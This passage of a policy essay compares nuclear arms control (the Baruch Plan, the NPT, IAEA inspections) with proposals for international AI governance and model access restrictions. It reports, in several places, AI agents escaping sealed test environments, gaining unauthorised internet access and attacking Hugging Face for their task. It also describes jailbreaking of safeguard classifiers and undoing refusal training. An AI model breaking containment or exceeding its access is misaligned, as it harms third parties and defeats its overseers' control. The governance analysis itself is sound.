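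The United Nations Charter allowed each of the five great powers to veto a punishment. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in atomic matters, arguing that a bomb "does not wait upon debate". The consultants had avoided the subject.

Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace all thought Baruch's fight to abolish the veto had little practical value. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with it, and no veto could stop them. Abolishing the veto might have given such a war legal backing and made allies easier to find, but this also gave the Soviet Union good reason to object, since it expected to lose most votes. French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to move the talks to technical questions, where agreement looked easier, but the Americans kept returning to the veto.

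### Gromyko's counter-proposal

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to begin with a ban on atomic weapons (*Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, 1946). According to a newspaper report of the time, *RUSSIAN VIEWS ON ATOMIC ENERGY* (National Library of New Zealand), his proposal would require countries to destroy their atomic weapons within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violations severely.

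National laws are a weak safeguard when the likely violator is a government. At a private meeting on 31 July, Gromyko replied that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, according to Papers Past's *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL*. But he insisted on keeping the veto, so the Soviet Union could have blocked any sanctions against itself. He also said the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

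On 30 December the commission adopted a report that included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place this vote in the Security Council. The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, which the Soviet Union could veto, and it never received it.

### Who had to go first

The plans differed most in the order in which each side would give things up.

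| Plan | First step | When the United States would give up its bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Bush, November 1945 | Countries share basic science | At the last stage, after inspections |
| Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | The Authority takes control of uranium and thorium | Left to negotiation |
| Baruch, June 1946 | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium and takes control of them | After the control system was working and the penalties were fixed |
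| Gromyko, June 1946 | Countries ban atomic weapons | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Soviet officials argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its atomic monopoly to force other countries to accept its plan, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The United States would reduce its arsenal only after each stage of control was in place.

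The order of steps in Baruch's plan was risky for the Soviet Union even if the Americans were sincere. Suppose the transition took five years, with the Soviet Union revealing its mines and plants at the start and the United States giving up its bombs at the end. If the agreement had a 20% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 33% chance of lasting all five. The Soviet Union would therefore face a two-in-three chance that the agreement would collapse after it had revealed these targets but before the United States had given up its bombs.

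Wallace made the same point to Truman by comparing the situation to a card game. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic progress and of its ore, and Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Baruch's proposed survey covered the whole world's ore, so it would also have exposed the Combined Development Trust's secret purchases. But losing that secret would have hurt the United States much less than losing its secrets would have hurt the Soviet Union.

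Gromyko's proposed sequence would have shifted the risk to the United States. The country had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and could have built replacements after destroying them, but without inspectors it would not have known whether it needed to.

Dividing the process into smaller steps would not have solved this. Two countries with bombs can destroy them at the same rate, but in 1946 the United States had bombs and the Soviet Union had mostly secrets, which it could not take back once revealed. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal military power among the changes that might have made a deal possible.

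### Why the talks failed

The simplest explanation is that Stalin was determined to have a bomb. He started his crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Holloway examines the cables Stalin and Molotov exchanged during the talks. They suggest Stalin was mostly concerned with how the Soviet position looked. On 12 October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, complained that it was stuck in "passive defense" because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking this weakness and proposed adding permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. Stalin agreed two days later, commenting only that atomic inspection should be separate from inspection of other arms reductions.

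Stalin would probably have said more if he had expected foreigners to inspect his atomic plants, but this is an inference, since the cables do not record a decision to refuse every agreement. The most direct evidence is Gromyko's statement, forty years later, that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. But Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either, so even by this account, what Stalin expected from the Americans was partly to blame.

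The second explanation for the failure is the terms the United States set. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) argues that Truman and Baruch would not compromise, and that more and more American officials believed the country could and should keep its nuclear monopoly. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch's team preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades.

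The Soviet complaint about American terms seems to have been at least partly sincere. Molotov told the General Assembly in October that the plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly, but he would have had reason to say so whatever he thought. Skobel'tsyn gave better evidence in 1946 when he advised that any controlling organisation would in reality probably be American. In November 1948, long after Baruch had gone, the Soviet delegation still had instructions to reject quotas on atomic production unless a ban on the weapons came with them.

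Secrecy hurt the attempt at international control mainly through its effects in Washington. Groves's forecast of a long American monopoly on the bomb, which few people had the information to contradict, made an agreement seem less urgent. In February 1946, news of Soviet atomic spying turned many Americans against cooperation. The cables Holloway describes do not suggest that American secrecy influenced Stalin, who had his own sources at Los Alamos.

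Soviet secrecy was a more basic obstacle, which more honest negotiators would also have faced. Inspectors in the Soviet Union could also have found targets for American bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

Domestic politics explains some of the American behaviour, including the choice of Baruch. Congress was also deciding whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home, and the parties took similar sides on that question and on international control. The scientists who supported international control spent much of 1946 lobbying on the domestic law. Soviet archives add little here, since Stalin decided atomic policy himself, but they do show that he heard about American interest from someone other than Baruch. On 20 November a Soviet official reported that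 the US ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith, wanted to see Stalin and had said Truman was interested in atomic control. Holloway's account does not mention any attempt to use this opening.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes to make the talks fail. Stalin's bomb programme and the inspection problem were probably the most important, because better American diplomacy would not have removed either. But the United States never offered to disarm early in return for real inspection, so it is not certain that Stalin would have refused such an offer, though the record gives little reason to think he would have accepted.

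### What Zaidi and Dafoe advise

Zaidi and Dafoe's main lesson for AI is that radical proposals can become official policy but often have shallow support. Baruch and Truman backed international control for a time and then lost interest. Advocates therefore need to bring in sceptics early and expect some of them to leave. Byrnes shut out powerful members of Congress in late 1945, and they then worked against him. Zaidi and Dafoe also want technical experts to learn politics, because opponents can easily dismiss them as naive.

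Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking for officials who are about to leave office, because such people may be freer to support idealistic policies. The evidence is weak. Stimson was about to retire when he proposed his covenant, but Zaidi and Dafoe say only that his coming retirement may have influenced him. The covenant also failed, perhaps partly because he was leaving.

### Whether AI needs a Hiroshima

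Another of their lessons is that a spectacular new technology, combined with a sense of international crisis, can make extreme proposals acceptable. If so, AI may lack the necessary sense of crisis. According to an essay published by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have recently reported that advanced models left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. These incidents alarmed Washington, but they have done no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives. In the essay's view, they are unlikely to create lasting pressure for oversight, but it would be too dangerous to wait for an event that does.

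The history of 1946 only partly supports the claim about shocks. Bohr, Bush and Stimson were all thinking about international control before Hiroshima, but governments did little with the idea until afterwards. Zaidi and Dafoe point to other conditions that added to the bomb's effect, including the recent end of a terrible war, public support for new international institutions, and a large movement of scientists. An AI disaster without similar conditions might not have the same effect.

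The opportunity was also brief. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report came out seven months after Hiroshima, and Baruch presented his plan after ten. Zaidi and Dafoe believe that by about then the US government had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. The plans came late partly because few people could work on them while the bomb was secret. AI is not secret in that way, so people can write detailed plans now and have them ready if a shock comes.

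A shock can also intensify competition. Hiroshima led American scientists to campaign for international control, but it led Stalin to speed up his bomb programme. An AI disaster that revealed a powerful military use could easily make rivals speed up too. An accident that harmed the AI's own developer would give rivals less reason to copy the technology, and might be a better starting point for an agreement. The United States and China agreed to an AI dialogue in September 2026 without a disaster to prompt them, although it includes nothing like the inspections Baruch proposed.

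### Whether a leader's proposal can succeed

Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND (2025) draw a different lesson. They think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that a proposal that locks in one country's technological lead will not seem fair to its rivals.

This describes how the plan looked more accurately than what it contained. If every stage had been completed, the United States would have lost its bombs and its control of the plants. During the transition, it would have kept its advantage and could have stopped halfway. It would also have kept thousands of people who knew how to make a bomb, and no treaty could have taken away that knowledge.

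The rule is also too broad. The 1968 treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and asked all others not to acquire them, and most countries joined. The narrower lesson of 1946 is probably that a strong rival will not accept terms that keep it behind if it expects to catch up soon, as Stalin correctly did.

For AI, much depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the best Chinese models are six months behind the best American ones. If both countries agreed to stop where they were, China would stay six months behind for as long as the agreement lasted. If they agreed on a ceiling at the current American level, China could catch up, and the American lead in models would disappear. The ceiling would be better for China but harder for American officials to accept. The United States would still have far more chips, so it could run many more copies of its models and pull ahead quickly if the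 agreement collapsed. Chinese negotiators would probably notice this, as Soviet negotiators noticed the stages in the Baruch Plan.

### International ownership of AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) want to revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea. According to Hatz, they accept that it would take a great deal of sovereignty from states and has no modern precedent, but think some new technologies may need solutions on that scale.

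An AI version of the 1946 plan might give an international body the largest data centres and the sole right to train the most capable models, which companies could use under licence. Any large data centre outside the body's control would be a violation, as a national uranium plant would have been under the 1946 plan. This would preserve the plan's best feature, because outsiders struggle to tell what a large data centre is being used for but would only need to know who owned it.

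A seizure would give less warning with AI. A country that took over an Authority plant would still have had to make a bomb, which Baruch estimated might take a year, but it could use a finished model as soon as it seized the data centre holding it. A thief who copied the weights might not be detected at all. The body could try to "denature" its models by training them to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo that training with much less effort than it takes to purify reactor fuel.

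Ownership would also be harder to transfer today. In 1946 a few governments owned nearly everything the Authority would have taken over. Private companies now own most data centres and sell their services to millions of customers, so governments would have to buy out the companies or seize their property.

The consultants' rule about balance would probably be the hardest for the United States to accept. They wanted to spread the dangerous plants among countries so that no side would be far ahead if the agreement broke down. An AI authority that followed the same rule would have to put some of its best chips in China, which American export controls are meant to prevent.

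## The non-proliferation treaty and the case for an AI equivalent

Under the Baruch Plan, an international body would have owned the world's dangerous atomic plants. Governments later built a much less demanding system, in which countries kept their plants but let inspectors check them, and five countries also kept their bombs. Most people who call for an international AI agency have the later system in mind, because it exists and because only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

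### The agency and the treaty

In 1953 President Eisenhower offered other countries nuclear technology on condition that they did not use it for weapons. He called the idea "Atoms for Peace", and governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 to carry it out. The agency promotes civil nuclear energy and inspects power stations and research reactors to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

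The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It is an exchange of promises:

- The five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not help others to get them.
- All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and accept the agency's inspections.
- Members help one another with civil nuclear technology.
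- The nuclear states promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, with no deadline.

The bargain is unequal, but a country without the bomb could still gain from it, because its neighbours made the same promise. Asterisk notes that regional treaties solve the same problem. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed one from 1967.

The civil nuclear help that the treaty promises can also bring members closer to a bomb. A member may legally build an enrichment plant to fuel its power stations and stop just short of making a weapon. Trade under Atoms for Peace had already brought many countries closer to that point before the treaty existed.

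### How inspectors count nuclear material

Under safeguards, each state first declares to the International Atomic Energy Agency how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, read the plant's records, and install seals and cameras. They concentrate on uranium and plutonium because producing these materials requires large buildings or gives off detectable emissions, while a country can assemble the finished weapon in a small laboratory (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*).

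Inspectors try to detect the loss of a single "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, or roughly enough for one bomb. Suppose a big plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent. Its accounts could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if none were missing. This is why the agency also needs the seals and cameras.

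Secret plants were a worse problem. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that they had missed most of a large weapons programme in Iraq, a treaty member. In the same decade the agency found that North Korea and Romania had secretly extracted plutonium. It responded with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors see more sites and data, but only in countries that accept it. About 140 had accepted it by 2023.

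The agency's older inspections repeatedly missed undeclared plants. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) is too generous to them when it calls the agency's safeguards extraordinarily successful, with Iraq as the exception. Later inspections under the Additional Protocol have had no known major failure, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023).

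However, they have faced at most a few serious attempts to cheat. If inspectors had a 70% chance of catching each attempt, they would catch all three out of three about a third of the time. A government that plans to cheat can also refuse the protocol.

The agency cannot force a government to do anything. When it finds a breach, its board can report the country to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Each of the five recognised nuclear states can veto action by the council.

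### Suppliers, allies and sanctions

In May 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civil use. That year the main exporting countries drew up a "trigger list" of equipment and materials that they would sell only if the buyer accepted inspections of them. They also began meeting as the London Club, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and wrote voluntary guidelines for the most sensitive exports. Members then put these rules into their own laws.

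The superpowers also pressed their allies not to build nuclear weapons. The United States renewed its promises to defend allies in Europe and Asia that did not build them, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. An American guarantee gave an ally less reason to want a bomb, and the United States could threaten to withdraw it if the ally pursued one.

Countries outside the alliances could face sanctions. Asterisk judges that sanctions have a mixed record against determined governments but probably discouraged others from seeking a bomb. This deterrent effect is hard to measure because a government that decides against a bomb programme rarely says that fear of sanctions was the reason.

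### Kennedy's warning and today's nine

In March 1963, when four states had the bomb, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. His warning was based on a secret study in which Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

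Of the eight countries on the list by McNamara's analysts, China and Israel had the bomb by that date, India and South Africa got one later, and the other four never did. Pakistan and North Korea also built bombs but were not on the list. The analysts seem to have looked mainly for countries with enough industry and money, and so missed two poorer countries that turned out to want a bomb very badly.

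Kennedy's number was a reasonable forecast of how many countries would be able to build a bomb. Asterisk counts about two dozen that have kept some capacity to do so as a hedge. But Kennedy and most forecasters of the time wrongly assumed that a country able to build a bomb would build one. The British politician Denis Healey was generalising from three cases when he wrote in 1960 that no country with the ability had yet resisted.

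The treaty cannot be credited with the whole difference between 25 and nine nuclear states, because Kennedy's figure of 25 was a warning and does not show how many there would have been without a treaty.

### What kept the number low

Asterisk and the essay that Minval published describe why particular countries stopped, or did not:

| Countries | Outcome | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Switzerland | Gave up their programmes | Cost |
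| South Korea, Taiwan | Gave up early programmes | American pressure, including a threat to end military support |
| Argentina, Brazil | Gave up their programmes | New democratic governments preferred regional cooperation |
| South Africa | Built six warheads, then dismantled them | The end of apartheid |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | Gave up Soviet weapons left on their soil | Economic and security assistance |
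| Libya | Gave up its programme | Long American and British pressure |
| India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | Built bombs and kept them | Determination, and the ability to withstand pressure |

Supply controls cannot explain Sweden's decision, because Sweden gave up before the suppliers drew up their lists. They explain more about the later cases, where they mostly caused delays. Pakistan got around them by buying parts through a secret network run by the engineer A. Q. Khan, but this took years. The effect of controls is also hard to separate from a government's own choice. Controls that make a bomb more expensive make a government more likely to decide against one, and historians will then attribute the decision to cost.

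Taiwan and South Korea are the best evidence that coercion can stop a country from building nuclear weapons. Each faced a hostile neighbour and had good reason to want a bomb, but both stopped because they depended on the United States for their defence. American pressure halted Taiwan's work in the 1970s. In 1988, after a senior scientist defected, the United States intervened again and made Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have supplied the plutonium. The United States also had leverage over Pakistan, but did not use it fully in the 1980s because it wanted Pakistani help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan.

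Most of the treaty's 191 signatories never seriously considered a bomb, so their compliance is weak evidence of the regime's strength. Of the dozen or so countries that worked on one after the treaty opened for signature, about a third (India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa) succeeded. By that measure, the regime did moderately well against governments that wanted a bomb, and lack of demand explains much of why other countries didn't build one. Lack of demand and the regime probably reinforced each other, since a government is less likely to want a bomb if it trusts its neighbours not to build one.

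Hardly any government will choose to do without capable AI. A nuclear bomb is useful only for fighting or threatening war, whereas an advanced model can also write software and help design drugs. The closest equivalent to a nuclear security guarantee would be a country's promise to let its allies use its models on good terms. An ally that trusted the promise might not bother to build its own.

### What force achieved

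Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. The essay in Minval credits the strikes with destroying both countries' nuclear programmes. That is roughly right for Syria, which did not rebuild, but wrong for Iraq, which went on to run the secret programme that inspectors uncovered in 1991 and that Baker describes as nearly successful. Special United Nations teams destroyed that programme, which they could do only because Iraq had just lost a war.

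Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what power stations need. In May 2025 the agency reported that Iran had about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This stock contained about 240 kilograms of uranium-235, or between nine and ten significant quantities, though Iran would normally have enriched it further before making bombs. The next month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites.

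The strikes damaged the plants, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer confirm where the uranium was. The dispute continued. The United States was at war with Iran again in 2026, and on 19 November Trump told President Xi Jinping of China that "Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

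As of December 2026 Iran has not tested a bomb, and the strikes may be part of the reason. But a government that has lost its declared plants to bombing has a strong reason to build the next ones in secret, as Iraq did. An attack on a data centre could likewise lead the victim to build in secret if it ended any inspections the victim had accepted.

### Three designs for an AI regime

In May 2023 the founders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The agency would oversee only projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how companies deployed them. It could find these projects by tracking computing power and energy use. The founders did not say what would happen if a government refused to admit inspectors. If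 the agency could only report the refusal to the Security Council, as the IAEA does, the United States and China could each veto any penalty against itself.

Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, sees a more basic difficulty. Nuclear inspectors know what a safe reactor looks like and which activities lead to a bomb, but in 2023 there was no such agreement about AI. Separating military from peaceful uses would not be enough either, since a civilian AI system that escaped its developer's control could be just as dangerous.

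The "Chips for Peace" plan, which the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe published in 2024, adapts Eisenhower's offer. A group of countries led by the United States and its allies would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits with others, and keep advanced chips from countries that might undercut the rules. The group would count chips and large models. Its members' own regulators would do much of the checking, and the main penalty would be losing access to chips.

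That penalty is more credible than a Security Council vote, because the members could impose it themselves. It would work badly against the United States, which is unlikely to cut itself off. It also depends on the coalition's control of chip production, which may not last. If "sharing the benefits" meant sharing chips, the plan could repeat the mistake of Atoms for Peace and help countries build what it was meant to control. Sharing access to finished models would carry less of that risk.

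Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a closer copy of the treaty. According to the essay in Minval, his scheme would allow only states with sufficiently developed domestic regulation to have powerful AI chips. The 1968 treaty used a cutoff date to define its privileged group, so no other country could ever qualify. Belfield's test would be fairer, and it would give governments a reason to regulate.

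But someone would have to inspect each country's regulators as well as its chips, and decide whether the regulators were good enough. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He would have been unlikely to accept a foreign body's finding that American rules fell short. The natural penalty for a country that fell short would be to stop selling it chips, but this would take a few years to have much effect because the chips it already had would keep working.

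### Baker's case for inspecting chips

Baker studies whether anyone could verify such a treaty. He considers rules on training large models with thousands of specialised chips, such as a rule that developers must stop training a model if its ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a set level on an agreed test.

He relies partly on a design by the researcher Yonadav Shavit. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that their fingerprints matched the record, without the developer having to publish the model.

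Inspectors can probably detect cheating by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of picking at least one that was used for the run. But this works only for declared chips. If the country had smuggled in the 10,000, inspectors could check every chip on the list and find nothing wrong, which is essentially how Iraq deceived the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors would therefore need to know how many chips the factories had made and who had bought them.

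Baker expects three main obstacles and argues that nuclear inspectors overcame something as difficult in each case:

- Companies and governments would worry about spies. But nearly all states disclose where their civil nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons.
- Inspections would cost money and interrupt work. Baker's rough calculation puts their direct cost at or below that of nuclear inspections.
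- There would be no precedent or legal authority for them. But strong nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers tried on-site inspection on medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

He does not claim the system is ready. Engineers would first have to develop affordable chip checks that protect companies' secrets, and governments would need to set up a limited inspection system they could expand when they had the will.

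Baker calls an obstacle to an AI treaty manageable if at least one nuclear agreement overcame something as difficult. This leaves a gap in his argument, because different agreements overcame different obstacles and an AI treaty would have to overcome all of them together. He also acknowledges that states currently care less about AI security than they did about nuclear weapons.

Robichaud argues that weak early AI rules are no cause for despair, because nuclear rules took three decades and several scares to become strong. Allison and Herzog likewise find that major improvements in nuclear detection came after crises. Thirty years may be far too long for AI, where a fixed limit on chips can become outdated in five, and that is a good reason to build the chip checks before there is a treaty.

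### Objections to the nuclear model

Afina and Lewis, writing for Chatham House, a London research institute, argue that the inspections would not work. Nuclear weapons need special materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is essentially software that developers design for mass use. This is a strong objection to any plan to find every copy of a model, but a weaker one to Baker's plan, which counts chips and looks only at large training runs. Inspectors could miss some later stages, such as fine-tuning a stolen model on a few machines, but nuclear inspectors also struggle to detect the last stage of building a bomb, so they concentrate on the earlier stages.

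In June 2023 they also objected that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and that fear of one distracted people from harm to minorities and other vulnerable groups. AI models have since escaped from their test environments, but the escapes did no large-scale harm, so they only partly answer the objection about evidence. A treaty limited to the largest training runs need not take much attention away from discrimination, which other regulators can deal with.

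Afina and Lewis would rather copy the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies can sell them, and the international panel that assesses climate science. Both are sensible models for other tasks, but a drug regulator has no power over a foreign government's secret project. A scientific panel can tell governments what the risks are, but it does not check what they are doing. Domestic approval could still come first. LaRoche and Panda favour that order, and Belfield's scheme would require it.

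The Minval essay, a Russian translation of a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, accepts that nuclear history can inspire AI policy but denies that it offers a template, partly because the nuclear record is worse than it looks. States determined to build a bomb and able to withstand pressure usually got one. Avoiding nuclear war also took a good deal of luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

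A non-proliferation regime can be worth having even if it only slows the spread, but this is less true for AI models than for bombs. North Korea's arsenal does not give anyone else a bomb, so the world can live with a regime that occasionally fails. If one country or company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, anyone can get it. An AI regime would therefore need a much lower failure rate to do as much good, at least where the danger comes from a capability the model already has.

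The essay also objects that AI is mostly in private hands and moves faster than governments can regulate it. AI Frontiers adds that rules designed for a weapon will not fit AI, because it is a general-purpose technology. Private ownership is the easiest of these problems, since the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects privately owned power stations. Speed and breadth are harder. A treaty could cover only the largest training runs and leave ordinary uses alone, but its members would have to keep agreeing on what counted as large.

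### Whether the United States and China share an interest

The 1968 treaty succeeded partly because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted more countries to be able to start a nuclear war. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both of them, and the Soviet Union particularly feared a West German bomb. The treaty also required very little of the two superpowers, which still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended.

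A similar AI treaty would let the United States and China continue developing AI while keeping dangerous models from everyone else, such as criminal groups and hostile smaller states. The two governments took a first step in September 2026, when they agreed to hold a dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". They were to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

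The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the two sides would use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December neither government appeared to have announced a first round of the dialogue.

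Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the agreement's scope both as "any military decisions" and as "major military actions". These are very different commitments, because armies make thousands of minor decisions a day. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

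The alert channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, five years before the treaty opened for signature. Small steps like this can lead to larger ones, and Baker's history includes several that did. But by 1963 the United States had long since given up trying to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, whereas it is still trying to keep the best AI chips from China. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the United States tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In this respect China's position is more like the Soviet Union's in 1946, when the United States was asking it to cooperate on safety while trying to stay ahead.

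The two governments do not seem to agree about third parties either. Leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which is the opposite of non-proliferation. Bessent complains that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, and his remedy is for American laboratories to keep their lead. According to NIPP (2026), an American defence research institute, China proposed a world AI cooperation body in July 2025. Five months earlier, Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

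Both governments would lose if a criminal group used a published model to attack banks or power grids, so their shared interest may be real even though they have done little about it. If each restricted what its own companies give to third countries, and accepted some loss of sales and influence, that would be a serious sign of this interest. The superpowers accepted a comparable loss in the 1970s, when they limited their own nuclear exports.

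## Restricting who may use a finished AI model

A company can keep a dangerous model from criminals or hostile states without needing a treaty, by choosing who may use it. This works until someone else builds or steals an equivalent. American developers began restricting their most capable models this way in 2026, and the US government soon wanted to help decide who got access.

### Four levels of access

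A developer can offer a finished model at four levels:

- Internal use: only the developer's own staff run the model, perhaps with a few outside testers.
- Vetted users: chosen organisations send requests to the model, often with some safeguards off, but do not get the weights.
- Public service with safeguards: anyone may send requests, but filters block some of them, and the developer can watch for misuse and ban customers.
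- Open weights: anyone may download the model and run it privately.

A developer can tighten access again at any of the first three levels, but publishing the weights is permanent. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer can then no longer monitor use, ban anyone or withdraw the model.

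A model can cause harm even if only its developer uses it. Gibbons recounts in War on the Rocks that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, in a sealed online environment with no customers involved. The agents found a weakness that let them onto the internet, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for their task.

### American bombs in Europe and reactors abroad

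Gibbons borrows the US Defense Department's term "surety", which means that weapons are safe, secure and under positive control. AI companies, by contrast, earn money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. But some nuclear arrangements share a benefit while trying to keep some control, and two of them resemble levels of access to AI models.

The United States has kept nuclear bombs at bases in allied European countries since the 1950s. American troops guard them, and nobody can arm them without codes that the host country does not have. Vetted access to a model similarly lets a trusted partner benefit from something the owner still controls. But the host country benefits without using the bombs, because their presence deters attack, whereas a vetted security team uses the model every day. The developer therefore has to worry about what the team asks for and who else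 might get hold of its login.

A public service with safeguards is more like a civil reactor that one country supplies to another for peaceful use only. That arrangement failed when India made plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a reactor from Canada, which had only India's promise of peaceful use and no way to switch the reactor off. An AI developer can cut off a customer within minutes, but misusing a model can also take much less time than misusing a reactor. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's Mythos model took 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already disclosed flaw in Windows.

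Open weights have no real nuclear counterpart. The Smyth Report of 1945 taught the public much about the bomb, but its readers still needed reactors and plutonium, whereas someone who downloads a model has the finished product.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI restrict

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it to only about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to give the defenders of important software a "head start". By 2 June, when Anthropic published *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers.

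A week later the company released its next model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to the Glasswing partners as Mythos 5, which came with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic says that separate AI systems called classifiers check what people ask Fable 5 to do. If a request seems to concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, a less capable model answers it instead. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests.

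The safeguards seem strong but not unbreakable. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets round the safeguards across a wide range of requests, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually succeed, and aims to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough for it to notice them first.

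By November 2026 the restricted version was Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes separate application programmes for security teams and life scientists. Security teams can also apply for advanced cyber functions on some of Anthropic's other models. The company has therefore moved from restricting a whole model to restricting particular functions of several models.

OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking skills only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios. Anthropic's comparison of the leading models lists OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, but gives a cybersecurity score for GPT-6 Cyber instead, which suggests that OpenAI also keeps the full cyber functions in a separate version.

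### Review by the US government

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the order has the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, use classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes.

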